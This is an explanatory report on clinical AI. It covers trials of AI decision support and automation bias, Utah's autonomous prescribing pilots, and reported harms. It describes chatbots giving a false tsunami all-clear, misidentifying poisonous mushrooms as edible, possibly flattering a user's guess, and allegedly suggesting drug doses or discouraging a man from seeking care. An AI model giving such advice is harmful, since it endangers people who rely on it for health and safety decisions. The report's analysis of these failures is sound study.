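A second trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' outcomes as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Three of the researchers worked for Penda and none for OpenAI.

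Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If patients there were more likely to get worse whoever treated them, the unadjusted comparison would have made the tool look worse than it was.

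The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit was hardly possible, since treatment failed for only about 20 of every 1,000 control patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks, even if the clinician makes a mistake that a reviewing physician would flag. This may be why outcomes did not clearly change, even though experts again found better notes and treatment plans in the AI group.

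An average can also hide rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credited AI Consult and said she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such a referral could matter enormously to one child but would barely affect the failure rate among thousands of patients, most of whom had infections.

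There were 27 hospitalisations and six deaths across both of the trial's groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare severe harm. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least partly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Most of the advice was sound, so the clinicians' usual mistake was probably following too little of it.

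### When the advice is wrong

Developers and regulators often rely on a clinician to catch a model's errors. Researchers test this safeguard by planting errors in the advice and counting how many clinicians accept them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that predates today's chatbots but gave one of the clearest results. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

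This tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested it with a chatbot in 2025. Its 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

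Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. The 76.1% includes the three cases in which the advice was sound. If the second group also scored 90.5% on those cases, they scored about 62% on the flawed ones, nearly 29 percentage points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations. The effect on those who did was therefore probably larger.

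The training didn't prevent automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial couldn't show this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It also had no physicians working without AI advice, so it could not test whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment with 223 health professionals that made this second comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made their decisions less accurate than they had been without any.

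Together these results suggest that a model can help clinicians on average and still make them do worse on the cases it gets wrong. Suppose clinicians are right 75% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The model then helps overall if its advice is correct more than 62.5% of the time. The threshold is higher if the wrong advice is mainly about dangerous cases.

### Warnings and explanations

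Clinicians might catch more errors if they knew which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

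Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point loss that flawed advice caused in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different cases and models. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

The warning may work less well in practice. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so physicians had frequent reason to check the traffic light. If only one in 100 were wrong, most warnings could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them. The three models could also give a green light to a falsehood they had all learned. The researchers planted errors that ChatGPT had not made, and other models may detect these more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

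Explanations are another possible remedy, but the evidence is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists were 7.2% more accurate when they saw a model's step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only its answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A radiologist can check an explanation against the scan, but a clinician without such evidence may only be able to judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable, and a fluent one will sound reasonable even when it is false.

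### Fewer reviews over time in Utah

Most trials keep a clinician in charge of every decision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that gradually reduces the clinician's role. Nolla Health's AI system can issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

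Utah had already allowed an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

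Reviews of this size can detect common errors but not rare ones. If each prescription independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, and reviewers notice every one, the chance of finding none among *n* prescriptions is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this chance for Nolla's first 100 and 500 patients and for the 1,250 in Doctronic's plan, assuming one prescription each.

| True rate of serious errors | None in 100 | None in 500 | None in 1,250 |
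|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 88% |

An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would go unseen in the first 500 cases about 61% of the time. If the system later treated 100,000 people, it would make about 100 such serious errors. Even if no errors appeared in 500 patients, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 167, at the 95% confidence level. Physicians would have to review about 3,000 prescriptions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000. After the first 500, reviewing the other 2,500 at 20 a week would take 125 weeks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts only 12 months unless the parties extend it.

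The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. The trials with planted errors make that doubtful, particularly when a physician sees the AI's choice before forming an opinion. If reviewers missed half of the errors, they would have a 78% chance of reviewing 500 cases without noticing an error that occurs in one in 1,000. Utah could reduce this problem by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see what the AI prescribed.

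Errors may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose 2% of patients are pregnant and the system prescribes an unsuitable drug to one in 20 of them. The overall rate is again one in 1,000, and the first 500 patients would include only about ten who are pregnant. A random weekly sample would rarely include pregnant patients, so physicians would find the error sooner if they reviewed more prescriptions for groups at higher risk.

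The restriction to acne treatments applied to the skin limits the harm an undetected error could do, and is probably a stronger safeguard than the number of reviews. The same review schedule would be much less reassuring for a drug like methotrexate, where one wrong dosing interval can kill. The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming legal liability for harm the AI's output causes, so the company has a financial reason to look for errors that the reviews miss.

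## Reports of harm in medicine and emergencies

Trials and sampled reviews can miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000. Such errors may be discovered only when someone gets hurt and a doctor, journalist or lawyer writes down what happened. A single well-described case can show that a chatbot's answer can lead to an injury, and how, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot or how often such injuries happen. If one in a million of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each day came to serious harm as a result, there would be about 14,600 injuries a year. At one in a billion, there would be about 15. A handful of published cases is compatible with either rate, because most injuries would never be written up.

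A case may also show whether the chatbot repeated a false source, relied on an outdated one, misread an accurate one, or invented the false claim.

### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medications or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

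The first clue was the patient's anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. It is normally positive, but his was 141 − 126 − 36, or −21. The laboratory's chloride sensor also responds to bromide, which is chemically similar, so a lot of bromide in the blood makes the chloride reading falsely high. After talking to poison control specialists, the doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

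As he improved, the man said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that the literature discussed reducing only sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

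The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, but inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, and they thought the answer had probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The model could therefore produce such an answer, but the man may have received a different one, because answers vary between attempts and depend on earlier messages.

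If the answer was about cleaning, it may have been true and become dangerous only when the man applied it to food. "Methotrexate is taken daily" is dangerous to a patient with arthritis for the same reason. Checking the answer against a chemistry source would not have caught the problem, but asking "Replace it in what?" might have. The answer could also have come from outdated texts, though nothing in the case indicates that it did. Many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide until the FDA eliminated its use between 1975 and 1989, so older texts describe people swallowing it routinely.

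The chatbot's share of the blame is also uncertain. The man said the experiment was his own idea, and he might have found bromide through an ordinary search. He was already distilling his own water and eating so restrictively that he lacked several vitamins. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but someone looking for a salt substitute might not think of the question as one about diagnosis or treatment.

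### A false all-clear during a tsunami warning

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast triggered tsunami alerts around the ocean. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, repeatedly told users that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's warning. In one post, Grok wrote that they had cancelled it at 3:23 pm because data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. The authorities had issued the warning at 2:43 pm and kept it in force until after 10:30 pm. The waves arrived in the evening, so anyone who believed the post could have gone back to the shore before then.

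Four minutes after making this claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were continuing, so two neighbours who asked at nearly the same time could have received opposite advice. Grok's error could have led people to ignore the danger. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) describes a different problem that evening, when AI-generated videos of enormous waves exaggerated the danger and drew millions of views.

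Users also reported wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above search results. One critic had added "+ai" to a search to bring up the summary, so people searching normally may not have seen it. Google responded that its search updates quickly and was now showing a dedicated alert.

No model could have learned about this warning in training, so a correct answer had to come from live information. Grok may have found an old notice about an earlier tsunami, misread a bulletin about another place, or repeated a false post on X. Or it may have invented the cancellation, including the time and the reason. The Star reports that Grok cited sources incorrectly, which fits either misreading or invention. Only someone with the pages that Grok retrieved could tell what happened.

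The danger passed without major damage, and The Star reports no injuries caused by the answers. But a larger tsunami could have killed people who trusted the same false all-clear.

### Poisonous mushrooms identified as edible

A mushroom poisoning in Japan is better documented in one respect, because experts identified what the man had eaten. Financial News' *What Is This Mushroom?* (2025), citing a Japanese broadcaster, reports that a man in his seventies picked the mushrooms in the mountains on 3 November 2025. According to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025), he tried to have a botanical garden check them the next day, but the staff were unavailable, so he uploaded a photo to an AI system. It answered that they were edible shiitake or oyster mushrooms, as he had thought.

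He grilled and ate them, and began vomiting about 30 minutes later. He went to hospital and recovered fully. The prefecture's natural history museum and the city's health division identified the mushrooms as tsukiyotake, a poisonous species that people often mistake for edible ones.

The system most likely misread the photograph. It could have done so even if every field guide in its training data was accurate, and retrieving one would not have helped if it had already misidentified the species. A photo may also not show the features that distinguish similar species, such as the raised band that helps identify tsukiyotake. If the man mentioned his own guess when he asked, sycophancy could also have contributed.

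The answer probably mattered, because he sought a second opinion before eating. But he already believed the mushrooms were edible and might have eaten them anyway. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) had already described people who became severely ill after AI systems misidentified mushrooms as edible. OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026) reports that two government agencies have warned against using AI to decide which mushrooms to eat in South Korea, where only 17% of native mushrooms are confirmed as edible.

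### Deaths and injuries alleged in lawsuits

Lawsuits can include saved conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case did not have. But a complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote.

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, the anti-anxiety drug Xanax and kratom, a plant-based supplement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports his family's allegation that ChatGPT had "actively recommended" combining kratom and Xanax that day. According to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death*, the complaint says that ChatGPT warned him about mixing drugs like Xanax with sedatives or opioids, but also suggested doses and never told him to get urgent medical help. If so, ChatGPT gave an accurate warning, undermined it with other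 advice, and left out the most important instruction.

Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that Nelson had once assured his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. But that would include all the internet's errors too.

Scott Winters, a pastor who survived blood clots in his lungs, also sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and convinced him that seeking medical care was unnecessary and might kill him. In Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. If these allegations are true, ChatGPT under-triaged him repeatedly over many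 conversations.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death earlier that year. They claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she went from 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to none, and that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death. Doctors also reduce epilepsy drugs gradually, so each step of a schedule could look normal even if the patient should never have stopped the drug. Epilepsy can itself cause sudden death, which makes it harder to establish whether she would have died anyway.

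### When advice leads to timely care

A chatbot's advice can also prevent harm, but well-documented cases are scarce. In the closest example from the trials, the Kenyan infant with a heart defect, AI Consult was prompting a trained clinician rather than advising a parent at home.

Cases where a chatbot helped are harder to document than injuries. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and the hospital treats a heart attack in time, the medical record may look like any other, and nobody has a reason to investigate. As in the bromide case, it would also be unclear whether the chatbot's advice changed the outcome, because the person might have called an ambulance anyway. Reported injuries alone therefore can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

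### Who records these events

ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates patient-safety problems, announced in 2026 that it was expanding its reporting network to cover AI errors. It said that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient.

Its survey covered 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI answers are wrong, and the people who were unsure may have missed errors.

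ECRI also publishes an annual list of health technology hazards. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains that ECRI selects topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, in one of which a chatbot gave dangerous advice about where to place a surgical electrode. The top ranking is therefore an expert judgement about risk, not a count of injuries. For the 2026 list, ECRI tested only general chatbots, not health products such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

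Reporting systems for medical devices also miss most chatbot harm, because general chatbots are not regulated as devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) describes a plan to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. This could improve the record of harm from hospital software, but it would not cover someone at home asking ChatGPT about salt.

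Public incident databases cover more kinds of AI but rely heavily on what others publish. In its heading for the bromide case, the AI Incident Database describes ChatGPT's reported suggestion as "leading to" the poisoning, which is a firmer conclusion than the doctors reached. The OECD monitor's entry on South Korean mushrooms is an AI-generated summary of a warning and doesn't report a poisoning. The number of entries therefore depends partly on press attention and on what each database counts.

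Many injuries probably never reach any of these reporting systems. If one in four injured people told a doctor about the chatbot, and one in 20 of those doctors reported it, only one injury in 80 would be recorded. The man with bromism did not at first mention taking anything unusual, and his doctors might never have learned that he had used ChatGPT if he had not recovered enough to tell them.

### Who answers for the harm

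In the United States, injured users and their families have mostly relied on existing law. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit in which the parents of someone who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. These are strict product liability claims, so plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness, but they do have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The parents in Winters and Wan also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

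No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's developer is liable for wrong medical advice. Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In Nelson's case, a court would have to consider the alcohol as well as the two drugs. OpenAI can also point to its terms of use, which tell users not to rely on its output as a sole source of information. The plaintiffs can reply that a general disclaimer does not replace a specific warning when someone asks about a dangerous combination.

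Governments can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Florida Attorney General has filed a complaint against OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and common law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *Scoop*, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency began its investigation in the summer of 2026 and reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

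The agency can subpoena information without having found a violation. The inquiry may also have little to do with medical advice. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links it to scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents. Documents about safeguards could still show what the companies knew about dangerous health answers, which outsiders can rarely learn from a single case.

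Responsibility for harm is clearer when a government assigns it in advance. Utah, for example, barred Nolla from disclaiming liability for its AI's prescriptions. No such agreement covers people who ask a general chatbot about salt, mushrooms or a tsunami.
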